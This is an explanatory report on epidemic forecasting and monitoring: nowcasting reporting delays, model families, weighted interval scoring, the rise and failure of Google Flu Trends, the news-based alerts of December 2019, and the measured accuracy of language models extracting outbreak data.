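# AI and big data in epidemic forecasting and monitoring, and the reliability of COVID-19 models

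## What an epidemic forecast is and how it is scored

An epidemic forecast is an estimate of how many people an infectious disease will make ill, send to hospital or kill in the coming days and weeks. Health agencies use forecasts to plan staffing and supplies and to tell the public what to expect. Forecasters work from surveillance data, which are the counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths that agencies routinely collect. Over the past two decades, researchers have added data collected for non-medical purposes, such as search queries, phone locations and restaurant bookings, and they adopted machine learning partly to make use of these data.

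Organised epidemic forecasting in the United States goes back to 2013, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started an influenza challenge called FluSight. *Machine learning for data-centric epidemic forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2024) lists successors for Ebola, dengue and COVID-19. The one for COVID-19, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, began collecting death forecasts in April 2020. A forecast hub is a public platform where many teams submit forecasts in the same format and on the same schedule, so that the organisers can score and combine them. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues) reports that 67 teams submitted almost 15 million forecasts of case numbers alone between July 2020 and December 2021.

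### From an infection to a number in a database

In early 2020, a typical coronavirus infection in Bavaria entered the statistics roughly twelve days after it happened. Symptoms appeared after an incubation period, for which *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026) uses a median of 5.1 days. The infected person then had to seek a test, a laboratory had to run it, and the result had to reach the local health authority and then the state office. Günther, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*, measured the time from first symptoms to report for the 13,071 Bavarian cases with a known onset date. The median was seven days, and a quarter of cases took eleven days or more. As the epidemic grew, the median delay rose from five days in early March to eight at the start of April.

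An agency can date such a case by the day of the report or by the day of first symptoms, and both choices distort the recent past. Counts by report date reflect infections from a week or two earlier. In Bavaria, daily reports were still climbing steeply after 20 March 2020, although Günther and colleagues later estimated that new illnesses had levelled off from about that day and then begun to fall. Counts by symptom date place each case on the day the illness began, but the newest days are incomplete because most people who fell ill yesterday are not yet in the database. This incompleteness, which statisticians call right truncation, makes the end of the curve bend downward even when the epidemic is growing.

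In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a small example to show the usual correction for reporting delays. They arrange case counts in a table with one row for each symptom date and one column for each day of delay. Older rows are full and recent rows have blanks on the right, so the known counts form a triangle. The full rows show what share of cases is usually reported by each delay. If four cases have been reported for today, and 40% are usually reported on the same day, the expected final count is 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10. The method then repeats the calculation for past dates, compares each estimate with the final count, and uses the size of the errors to put a range around the 10. The result is a nowcast, an estimate of the current level of disease made before the reports are complete.

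The correction works only as long as the pattern of delay stays the same. Günther and colleagues tested several versions on synthetic data in which the delay drifted over time. The version that assumed a constant delay gave 95% ranges that contained the true number just 53% of the time. The ranges from versions that let the delay change every two weeks did so 95% of the time.

Reporting delays vary widely between diseases and data sources. According to *Nowcast-It*, which presents a software toolbox for these corrections, delays last several days for influenza, months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS, and few reports arrive at weekends. Later changes to a published count are called data revisions, and many forecasters call them "backfill" because most come from late reports. Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*,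 tracked COVID-19 figures through successive releases. Massachusetts case counts were over 90% complete within seven days. Insurance claims with a COVID-19 diagnosis took about 60 days to reach that level in the north-eastern states, and the claims figures for 1 August 2021 took more than 180 days to stabilise in most states. Counts nearly always grow as late reports arrive, but a percentage, such as the share of tests that come back positive, can rise or fall because its numerator and denominator fill in at different speeds.

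Correction helps most in the first days. One day after a given date, the raw Massachusetts figure for that date was off by a factor of nearly 13 on average, while the estimate from Tang and colleagues' model was off by about 13%. The model did worse in the Omicron wave of winter 2021–22, when reporting habits changed abruptly and the delays it had learned from no longer applied. The newest figure is therefore the least reliable, and it is hardest to correct when case numbers are changing fastest.

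In 2021 Germany tracked a "7-day hospitalisation incidence" that assigned each patient to the day the local authority registered the infection, even if the patient was admitted much later. Recent values were therefore badly incomplete. Even so, according to *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, thresholds on this figure for a time determined how strict the country's restrictions should be.

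### Nowcasts, forecasts and scenario projections

An epidemic forecast is a statement, usually with probabilities, of what agencies will report in the coming weeks. A forecast of cases can therefore be right about the disease but wrong about the reported count, because testing fell or a backlog cleared.

In practice the line between nowcast and forecast is blurred. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) describes a report that New Zealand's forecasters completed for the health authorities on 1 August 2025. Because of reporting delays, their usable data ended on 27 July for COVID-19 and on 19 July for influenza, so the first 13 days of their 28-day influenza forecast had already passed. Each week, a US hub for tracking coronavirus variants collects daily estimates for dates from 31 days in the past to 10 days in the future,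 and *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) calls all of them nowcasts.

Most forecasts now come with prediction intervals. A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain the value later observed with 95% probability. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked each team for a median and eleven prediction intervals, ranging from 10% to 98%. Together, these give a fair picture of the spread of outcomes the team considered possible.

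Scenario projections, unlike forecasts, estimate what would happen if stated assumptions held, such as no lockdown or 80% vaccine uptake. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, call forecasts unconditional predictions and scenario projections conditional ones. A forecaster who is unsure whether schools will close has to include that uncertainty in the forecast, which widens the prediction intervals. A scenario modeller can run the model once with schools open and once with them closed, without estimating which is more likely.

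The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which started in December 2020, usually combined two levels of one factor with two levels of another, for example low and high vaccine uptake with a less and a more transmissible variant. The organisers attached no probabilities to the four resulting projections, so it is a mistake to read the worst of them as a prediction. The projections are also hard to score, because when one misses, the assumptions may have been wrong, or the model may have been wrong given the assumptions. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, tried to separate the two by scoring only the weeks in which a scenario had stayed close to events. These periods lasted 22 weeks on average before an unforeseen variant took over.

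Runge and colleagues think epidemiologists tend to distinguish too sharply between scenarios and forecasts, because a set of scenarios that covers the main uncertainties becomes a forecast once somebody assigns a probability to each. The vocabulary is also unsettled. In a talk summarised in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London used "projection" for an extrapolation of current conditions and "scenario" for one with changed conditions, and complained that people call them all "forecasts".

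### Compartmental, statistical and machine-learning models

The oldest family in regular use consists of compartmental models, which Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, introduced. A compartmental model sorts a population of N people into states and moves them between the states by equations of transmission. The simplest version has three states: susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). *Infectious Disease Modeling*, a review article, gives the equations as

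$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the recovery rate, or one divided by the length of the infection in days. The term βSI/N is the number of new infections per day. It is subtracted in the first equation and added in the second, and recoveries are subtracted in the second and added in the third.

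The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. (The letter R also stands for the recovered group.) If an infection lasts five days, so that γ is 0.2, and β is 0.5, then R₀ is 2.5. As people recover and become immune, the reproduction number falls, and at any moment it equals R₀ × S/N, where S/N is the share of the population still susceptible. The epidemic grows while this number is above 1 and shrinks once it falls below 1, which in this example happens when 60% of the population has been infected.

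Forecasting with such a model is hard because small errors in its parameters compound. Early on, when nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow by a factor of e^(β−γ) each day. In the same example, suppose the modeller puts β at 0.55 when the true value is 0.5, which is 10% too high. The forecast is then double the true number after two weeks and four times the true number after four. Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting*, name this sensitivity as a common problem in fitting compartmental models, and note that the equations assume a perfectly mixed population, in which everyone meets everyone else. Modellers relax that assumption by adding states (usually an "exposed" state for the incubation period), by splitting the population into regions connected by travel, or by simulating individual people and their contacts.

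A harder problem is that β depends partly on how many people an infected person meets, and people meet fewer others when the news is bad. Of the 26 case-forecasting models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, only three assumed that distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period.

Statistical models do not represent transmission. An autoregressive model, for instance, predicts next week's count as a weighted sum of the last few weeks' counts, with weights chosen to best fit past data. Others find earlier seasons that resemble the present one and assume that it will continue similarly. These methods suit influenza, which returns every winter and has left a long record. A new disease has no earlier seasons, which is one reason COVID-19 was so hard to forecast.

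Machine-learning models also learn from past data, and a 2024 review by Rodríguez and colleagues groups them with the statistical models, though they are more flexible. A neural network can take in mobility, search queries, weather and the case counts of neighbouring regions together, and find combinations that no analyst specified. It needs a lot of data to do so, and its users often cannot tell why it produced a particular output. This family also includes large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can read, write and program.

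Hybrid models combine compartmental equations with machine learning. In some, a machine-learning component estimates the transmission rate β from mobility or policy data, and a compartmental model uses it to make the forecast. In others, the compartmental model forecasts first and a learned component corrects its systematic errors. Researchers have also trained neural networks on epidemics simulated by a compartmental model, because there are too few real ones to train on. Hybrid models are attractive because the equations rule out impossible forecasts, such as more infected people than the population contains, while the data are used to estimate quantities that the equations don't specify.

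Most hubs also publish an ensemble, a forecast that combines those of several models. How the forecasts are combined affects the ensemble's width. Suppose one model gives a range of 90 to 110 and another a range of 190 to 210. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends yields 140 to 160, a range to which both models gave little probability. Averaging the probabilities instead yields a wide forecast with one peak near 100 and another near 200. Howerton and colleagues explain that the first method treats the models as imperfect measurements of one underlying distribution, while the second treats them as competing hypotheses. In its fourth round, the Scenario Modeling Hub switched to a form of the second method that leaves out the highest and lowest values.

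### The interval score and the weighted interval score

A first check on a set of intervals is their coverage, the share of later values that fall inside them. If a team's 95% intervals contain 70% of later values, the team is overconfident. A score also has to reward narrow intervals, because coverage alone can be met with useless forecasts. A forecaster could reach exactly 95% by giving an extremely wide interval in 19 weeks out of 20 and one that misses in the twentieth.

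The interval score does this for a single interval. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for epidemiologists. For an interval with lower end l and upper end u that should contain the observed value y with probability 1 − α,

$$IS_\alpha(F,y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u)$$

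where F is the forecast and **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The score is the width of the interval, plus a penalty when the observed value lies outside, in proportion to how far outside it lies. Lower is better. For a 95% interval α is 0.05 and each case beyond the edge costs 40 points, and for a 50% interval it costs 4.

The factor 2/α makes the score proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected result by stating what they believe. Raising the upper end of the interval by one case always adds one point for width, and it saves 2/α points whenever the observed value lies above the interval. The added and saved points balance on average when the observed value has an α/2 chance of lying above the upper end, or 2.5% for a 95% interval, which is where an honest forecaster would put it.

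The weighted interval score, or WIS, combines the median m with K intervals:

$$WIS(F,y) = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}(F,y)\right)$$

If a forecast has no intervals, its weighted interval score (WIS) is the distance between the median and the observed value. The WIS therefore extends the ordinary forecast error to forecasts with probabilities, in the same units. It is the sum of three penalties, for wide intervals, for predicting too little and for predicting too much, which helps a team see what went wrong. *EpiFlow* (2026) describes the WIS as the field's de facto standard.

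Two forecasts of next week's hospital admissions both have a median of 100. The narrow one has a 50% interval of 90–115 and a 95% interval of 60–150, while the wide one has intervals of 70–140 and 40–220. Each forecast has two intervals, so K is 2 and the divisor is 2.5. If 170 patients arrive, the narrow forecast's 50% interval scores 25 for its width and 4 × 55 = 220 for the miss, and a quarter of that sum is added to the total. Its 95% interval scores 90 for its width and 40 × 20 = 800 for the miss, and a fortieth of that sum is added.

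| | Narrow, 170 observed | Wide, 170 observed | Narrow, 105 observed | Wide, 105 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the median's error | 35 | 35 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% interval, weighted | 61.25 | 47.5 | 6.25 | 17.5 |
| 95% interval, weighted | 22.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Sum | 118.5 | 87 | 11 | 24.5 |
| **WIS (sum ÷ 2.5)** | **47.4** | **34.8** | **4.4** | **9.8** |

The narrow forecast scores 5.4 points better in the quiet week but 12.6 points worse in the surge, even though its median is no worse. Overconfidence worsens the score most in a surge, when hospitals most need a warning. Real forecasts were also most overconfident during surges. Lopez and colleagues found that fewer than half of later case counts fell inside the 95% intervals during the growth phases of three US waves.

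An average over a whole season can hide this. With the figures above, the wide forecast has the better average score only if more than three in ten weeks are like the surge. A team with narrow intervals can therefore score well over the season and still forecast badly whenever the epidemic starts to grow, so readers should ask for separate scores for each phase of the epidemic.

The WIS also penalises very bad misses fairly lightly. In the example, the narrow forecast's disadvantage stays at 32.6 points however far admissions rise above 220. The older logarithmic score, which FluSight used, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, so it falls to minus infinity if that probability was zero. Bracher and colleagues compare the two scores on a case in which 190 is observed. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and is more spread out than forecast G, which has a mean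 of 80. F does slightly better on the logarithmic score because its longer tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. G does better on the WIS, with 87.8 to F's 103.9, because its numbers lay nearer to 190. A hospital that prepared for G's bad case would have had 128 beds ready, compared with 118 for F's. Bracher and colleagues prefer the WIS for COVID-19 but grant that the logarithmic score may be better where a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

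### Baselines, relative scores and information leakage

A weighted interval score (WIS) of 35 would be excellent for California but very poor for a small county, so forecasters compare each model with a baseline, a deliberately simple forecast that a useful model must beat. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's baseline used the latest week's count as its median forecast for each of the next four weeks. This baseline is hard to beat because an epidemic changes only modestly in most weeks, so a model is most useful around turning points.

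Relative WIS is a model's WIS divided by that of a reference forecast, such as the baseline, so a value below 1 means the model did better than the reference. Teams do not all forecast the same weeks and places, so a team that skipped the difficult weeks would look misleadingly good on a plain average. The Forecast Hub therefore compared models in pairs, according to a 2022 survey by Rodríguez and colleagues. For each pair, the evaluators divided one model's mean WIS by the other's, and they gave each model the geometric mean of its ratios.

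An otherwise fair comparison of models is misleading if building or testing them used information that would not have been available when the forecasts were made. This is called information leakage, and it most often happens because data are revised. A researcher who tests a model in 2023 on the case counts of January 2021 will usually download the final counts, which include late reports, whereas a forecaster in January 2021 had incomplete and partly wrong counts. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* warns that testing on finalised data gives a best-case result, which can overstate performance. Leakage can also occur when a researcher chooses a model's settings using data from the test period, or when a language model was trained on text about the wave it is supposed to predict.

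To prevent leakage through revisions, researchers can keep every release of the data and give the model only the version that existed on each forecast date. Several public archives now allow this for influenza and COVID-19. Using these versions makes a retrospective evaluation, a test on past data, more reliable. Forecast hubs provide a stronger test, prospective evaluation, which scores forecasts that teams submitted before anyone knew the outcome. Neither evaluation shows how well a model will work elsewhere. To check that, researchers use external validation, which tests the model on data from places, people or times other than those used to build it.

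Delay also reduces the value of any early-warning signal, however well it correlates with the disease. An indicator that runs two weeks ahead of reported cases but takes a week to reach the analyst gives one week of warning. An indicator whose recent values change substantially as late reports arrive may track cases closely only in hindsight.

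## Search queries and news alerts, from Google Flu Trends to the first warnings of COVID-19

In the 2000s the CDC's influenza figures reached the public one to two weeks late. They came from ILINet, a network of clinics and doctors who report each week what share of their patients' visits were for influenza-like illness (ILI), roughly a fever with a cough or sore throat. In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, a website that used people's searches to produce an estimate, or nowcast, of the same share about a day after each week ended.

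### How Google Flu Trends worked

People with flu often look up symptoms or remedies before they see a doctor, or without ever seeing one. Google's engineers did not decide in advance which searches mattered. As Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, explain, the team counted how often Americans typed each of 50 million common queries, week by week and state by state. A query meant an exact sequence of words, misspellings included. The engineers then compared each query's history with the ILINet figures for 2003 to 2007, ranked the queries by how closely they matched, kept the top 45 and fitted a single equation to their combined volume:

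$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$$

P is the share of doctor visits for ILI, Q is the share of all searches that match one of the 45 queries, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and using it keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. When both shares are small and β₁ is near 1, doubling the share of flu searches roughly doubles the estimated share of ILI visits.

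Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2008) introduced the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They chose the number of queries by adding them one at a time from the top of the ranking and checking how well the sum predicted weeks they had left out of the fitting. The fit was best at 45 queries and dropped steeply when they added the 81st, "oscar nominations", a search that peaks every winter for reasons unrelated to flu.

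The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine US regions in a season that the team had not used to fit the model. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, describes this result as "97% accurate", a common misreading. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so an estimate that was always double the true figure would still have a correlation of 1. The test season was also an ordinary winter. Cook and colleagues point out that the model was built on five years of data containing only seasonal flu, so nobody could know how well it would work for anything else.

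### The missed pandemic and the overestimated winters

A new strain of H1N1 influenza reached the United States in the spring of 2009. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten seasons of Google's estimates with official data and found that the original model missed this first wave. Nationally, the model picked up 3% of the visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) above the level normal for the time of year. In New York City, ILI accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits in the peak week, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

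Google revised the Flu Trends model in September 2009, using data from the pandemic's first months, and replaced the published history with the new model's estimates. These put the spring wave at 94% of its official size. To anyone who downloaded the series later, the tool would have appeared to have detected the pandemic. This was a clear case of information leakage.

The revised model then erred in the other direction. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The worst season was 2012–13. Olson and colleagues found that Google's national estimate peaked at 10.6% of visits, compared with an official peak of 6.1%, and that it overstated the size of the epidemic by a factor of 2.7. The estimates crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks too early and peaked three weeks too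 late. Yet they explained 90% of the week-to-week variation in the official series that season (an R² of 0.90), so checking only the correlation would not have revealed these errors.

Olson and colleagues also separated the weeks that Google had used for fitting from the weeks in which the model ran live.

| R² against official data | Original model, fitting period | Original model, live | Revised model, fitting period | Revised model, live |
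|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Performance was worse in live use than in the fitting period in every row except the revised model in New York City, where it improved. The original model's performance fell most in the smallest area.

### Why the estimates went wrong

Some of the trouble came from how Google chose the queries. Lazer and colleagues note that the engineers had searched 50 million candidates for the best match to 1,152 data points. Those points covered only a few winters in nine regions with similar epidemics. Among 50 million series, many will peak in January for a few years running, by chance or because they follow the calendar. Google's team removed obviously unrelated queries by hand, such as searches about high school basketball. This did not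 solve the underlying problem, since a query about bronchitis can also match the flu data mainly because both rise in winter.

The 2009 failure has a better-documented cause, a change in how people searched. Cook and colleagues sorted the original model's queries by topic. Complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, including the misspelling "pnumonia", accounted for 48% of the search volume, and symptoms of flu itself for only 8%. During the pandemic, searches for complications were far lower than expected from the official flu figures. "Symptoms of flu" continued to track those figures closely, while "symptoms of bronchitis" fell well short of them. Searches for "swine flu" soared, but the model did not include them because the phrase had no history of matching flu seasons. The official figures may also have become less comparable with those from earlier seasons, since people with mild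 illness went to the doctor more readily than usual in the first weeks of the pandemic.

The revised model used about 160 queries, and those about flu symptoms made up 69% of the search volume. Cook and colleagues wrote that including the pandemic made them more confident in future estimates. The model's performance in the following years didn't justify that confidence, and the explanation for the 2011–2013 errors is less settled. The *Social media* review attributes them to heavy news coverage, which prompts healthy people to search, and to the difficulty of telling flu from illnesses with similar symptoms.

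Lazer and colleagues put more weight on changes to the search engine. In 2011 Google started suggesting additional related searches, and in February 2012 it started showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if no more people had flu. The timing fits, but the evidence is circumstantial, and outsiders could not test the idea directly because Google never published the full list of queries.

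### Search data combined with official counts

Lazer and colleagues also compared the average error of three ways to estimate the current week's ILI share. Google Flu Trends was off by 0.486 percentage points, a simple projection from the CDC's two-week-old figures by 0.311, and a model that used both by 0.232. The search tool was therefore less accurate on its own than a projection from old official data, but it contained information that those data lacked.

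Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) built this idea into a method called ARGO, for autoregression with Google search data. *Robust two-stage influenza prediction model considering regular and irregular trends* gives its equation as

$$y_t = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{52}\alpha_j\,y_{t-j} + \sum_{i=1}^{K}\beta_i X_{i,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here y_t is the ILI share in week t, the first sum runs over the official figures for the previous 52 weeks, and X_{i,t} is the volume of search term i in the current week. The fitting procedure penalizes large weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful terms to exactly zero and reduces the risk from chance correlations. Each term also has its own weight, so the influence of one misleading query can be reduced without affecting the others.

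The model is refitted every week. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, which applied ARGO to eight Latin American countries, used only the latest 104 weeks for each refit. If people change how they search, or Google changes its website, data from before the change gradually drops out of the fit. The official figures in the model also limit the error a news scare can cause. Suppose last week's official share was 2%, and a television report about flu doubles the searches, so that a model based on searches alone estimates 4%. A model that gives nine-tenths of the weight to the official figure and one-tenth to the searches estimates 2.2%. But if flu had really doubled to 4% that week, the same model would still have estimated 2.2%.

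The results since have been good, though mostly in tests on past data. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States* compared ARGO in each state with Google Flu Trends, rescaled to match each state's official level, and with a model that used only the past year of official figures. ARGO did better than both. Because ARGO contains the official-figures model, any gain over that model had to come from the added data, which here included electronic health records as well as searches. Ning, Yang and Kou (2019), in *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*, combined national and regional searches because searches from a single region are sparse and noisy. Their method's error for 2009 to 2018 was 30% below that of the best alternative they tested. Later work groups related queries, but *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for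 enhanced influenza-like illness tracking* still describes many limitations in the field.

Google stopped publishing Flu Trends estimates in 2015. ARGO and later models based on it address most of the criticisms of Flu Trends, but they need a long official record of the disease and regular new counts. A new disease has neither, so health agencies rely on news reports instead.

### Monitoring news and reports

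Event-based surveillance means searching unstructured information, such as news articles, official notices, social media posts and emails from doctors, for signs of outbreaks. The World Organisation for Animal Health dates the main systems to 1994 (ProMED), 2006 (HealthMap) and 2017 (EIOS, a platform hosted by the World Health Organization). ProMED is an email list on which expert moderators select, check and comment on reports. HealthMap, at Boston Children's Hospital, is largely automated. BlueDot, a Toronto company founded by the physician Kamran Khan, scans text in dozens of languages and adds airline ticketing data. Its epidemiologists review the output before clients receive it.

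The software in these systems continuously collects new pages, keeps those that mention a disease or symptom together with a place, and groups articles about the same event. Some systems also assign a severity score. The software detects writing about disease, not disease itself, so it depends on a doctor, official or journalist noticing something and putting it online.

### 30 and 31 December 2019

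The first coronavirus patients in Wuhan had fallen ill by early December 2019. By 27 December, Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a hospital there, had reported a cluster of unusual pneumonias to the local authorities. Outside monitoring systems had nothing to detect until 30 December, when the city's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals and copies leaked onto Chinese social media.

In February 2020, the Associated Press reconstructed the hours that followed. The table combines its account with the timeline that WHO later published. Wuhan is 13 hours ahead of Boston and New York in winter.

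| Wuhan time | US Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December, afternoon and evening | 30 December, early morning | The Wuhan health commission sends hospitals notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, and copies leak online |
| 31 December, about 08:00 | 30 December, about 19:00 | Marjorie Pollack, a New York epidemiologist and ProMED's deputy editor, starts work on an alert after a contact emails her a link to a post about the notice |
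| 31 December, 12:12 | 30 December, 23:12 | HealthMap sends an automated alert about unidentified pneumonia in Wuhan and rates it 3 out of 5 for seriousness |
| 31 December, before 13:00 | 30 December, before midnight | ProMED publishes a longer notice that asks readers for more information |
| 31 December, early afternoon | 31 December, after midnight | The Wuhan commission publicly reports 27 cases, seven of them severe |
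| 31 December | 31 December | BlueDot warns its clients, WHO's China office finds the commission's statement, and WHO's EIOS platform picks up the ProMED notice |

The automated alert came less than an hour before Pollack's report, but she had started work about four hours before the alert and spent the time looking for corroboration. She remembered that the SARS outbreak of 2003 had begun with similar rumours, and she treated the report as urgent. HealthMap's researchers took days to recognise the importance of their alert.

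How early the alerts were depends on which official notice they are compared with. They came an hour or two before the Wuhan commission's public statement. WHO knew of the cluster the same day but did not mention it publicly until 4 January 2020 and published its first outbreak notice on 5 January, so the alerts reached the public four or five days before WHO's notices. Press accounts often credit BlueDot with a nine-day lead over WHO, but that figure is based on a later WHO statement, on 9 January. Some governments acted in the meantime, including Taiwan, which began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December.

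The alerts did not estimate how far the disease would spread, and could not have. The reports gave a count of patients but no information about who had infected whom, so nobody could estimate the reproduction number from them. The cluster of 27 pneumonia cases could have come from a contaminated market stall and spread no further. The Wuhan commission said it had found no clear evidence of spread between people, and Chinese authorities did not confirm such spread until 20 January.

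BlueDot went furthest because it could combine the report with flight data. In January, Khan and colleagues published a ranking of the cities that received the most air passengers from Wuhan. Bangkok was at the top, and Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January. The expected number of exported cases is the number of travellers multiplied by the share of them who are infected. Ticketing data supply the number of travellers, but in early January nobody knew the share infected. The ranking therefore showed where the virus would probably go first, but not how many cases to expect or what would happen after they arrived.

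### False alarms and missed events

The warnings of December 2019 look clear now because everyone knows which one mattered. On an ordinary day an analyst sees hundreds of reports, most of which turn out to be unimportant. Few agencies have measured how well the systems handle this volume. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such evaluation, in which Germany's Robert Koch Institute tested its own use of EIOS for two weeks in July 2023.

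The duty officer screened articles from 56 chosen sources, as usual, while an evaluator screened articles from more than 1,000. Over the two weeks, the institute's team reported 20 events that it judged relevant to Germany.

| | 56 chosen sources | Over 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Relevant events found by the day of screening | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Relevant events per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

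The wider search returned 34,408 more articles and found one more event. It also found events half a day earlier at the median. Four of the 20 events came through restricted official channels outside EIOS, such as the European Union's early warning system. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 events, and the 95% interval for the chosen sources runs from 53% to 88%.

Both percentages probably overstate the system's performance. The 20 events were ones the team itself had found and reported, so outbreaks that nobody noticed were not counted, as Martín-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge. They also checked the 56 sources in December 2023 and found only 35 still active. Sixteen had supplied no articles since July or earlier, but EIOS did not list them as inactive, and the team had no routine way to tell them apart from sources with nothing to report.

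The effect of the alerts was also uncertain. Of 223 events that the team reported between February and August 2023, 27 reached the weekly teleconference of federal and state epidemiologists. When the evaluators asked the six officers whether the events they found through EIOS led to public health action, two agreed, two disagreed and two neither agreed nor disagreed.

### Language models as readers of outbreak reports

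Large language models can in principle read the 34,408 additional articles that no officer has time for, which should help if reading is the bottleneck. WHO released a new version of EIOS in the autumn of 2025. According to EIOS Newsletter, written by the platform's team, it adds AI functions, new data sources and a multilingual interface, and was developed with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and an outside vendor. More than 110 countries and about 30 organisations use EIOS, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. Boston University and HealthMap launched their own platform, BEACON, in April 2025. *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* (2026), a blog post, calls it the first event-based system designed around generative AI. According to *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance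 platform* (2026), from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the agency will introduce a multilingual platform called Epi+ in nine pilot countries in 2027. It trained 40 national epidemiologists and technical experts for the platform in Rome in November 2026.

The Joint Research Centre has published error rates for the basic task of turning a written report into a row of data. In *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph*, Consoli, Coletti and colleagues (2025) gave three open models WHO's outbreak notices and asked each for the disease, country, date, cases and deaths. A majority vote settled disagreements, so if the models returned 15, 17 and 15 cases, the system recorded 15. They then tested the method on 171 reports that human experts had already labelled. The test left out deaths because the experts had not labelled them. In the table, precision is the share of the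 system's answers that were right, and recall is the share of the experts' entries that it found.

| Item | Three models voting: precision | Three models voting: recall | GPT-4: precision | GPT-4: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.988 | 0.931 | 0.981 | 0.928 |
| Date | 0.928 | 0.813 | 0.913 | 0.734 |
| Disease | 0.794 | 0.988 | 0.756 | 0.945 |
| Confirmed cases | 0.788 | 0.591 | 0.673 | 0.589 |

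Case counts were the weak point. The voting system missed about four in ten of the counts that the experts had recorded, and about one in five of those it gave was wrong. A count is harder to extract than a country because a report may contain several: suspected and confirmed, new and cumulative, one district and the whole nation. (The combined scores that Consoli and colleagues print for the voting system do not quite follow from its precision and recall, so the table leaves them out.)

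Consoli and colleagues also added up the extracted cases of MERS, a coronavirus disease, in Saudi Arabia and compared the yearly totals with WHO's. A perfect match would have given a regression slope of 1, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.10 to 0.62. They suspect that the notices from 2013, when the epidemic was new, mixed possible with confirmed cases. Without that year the interval was 0.30 to 0.69, still below 1. The extracted data are therefore good enough to show that an outbreak is happening, and roughly when and where, but not to fit a transmission model.

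The models in this test date from 2023 and 2024, and today's are much more capable, so current error rates are probably lower. The Commission's advice remained cautious in 2026. In July the Joint Research Centre's *The Digital Health Perspectives* described models fine-tuned on EIOS data and listed their remaining faults, including invented facts, opaque reasoning and slow updating of knowledge. In August the centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) reported that AI could gather scattered outbreak information faster than manual review, but called the research exploratory. Some responders already use such tools for routine writing, and Euronews' *AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that AI has cut the time needed to produce a situation report in Africa's Ebola response from a day to an hour.

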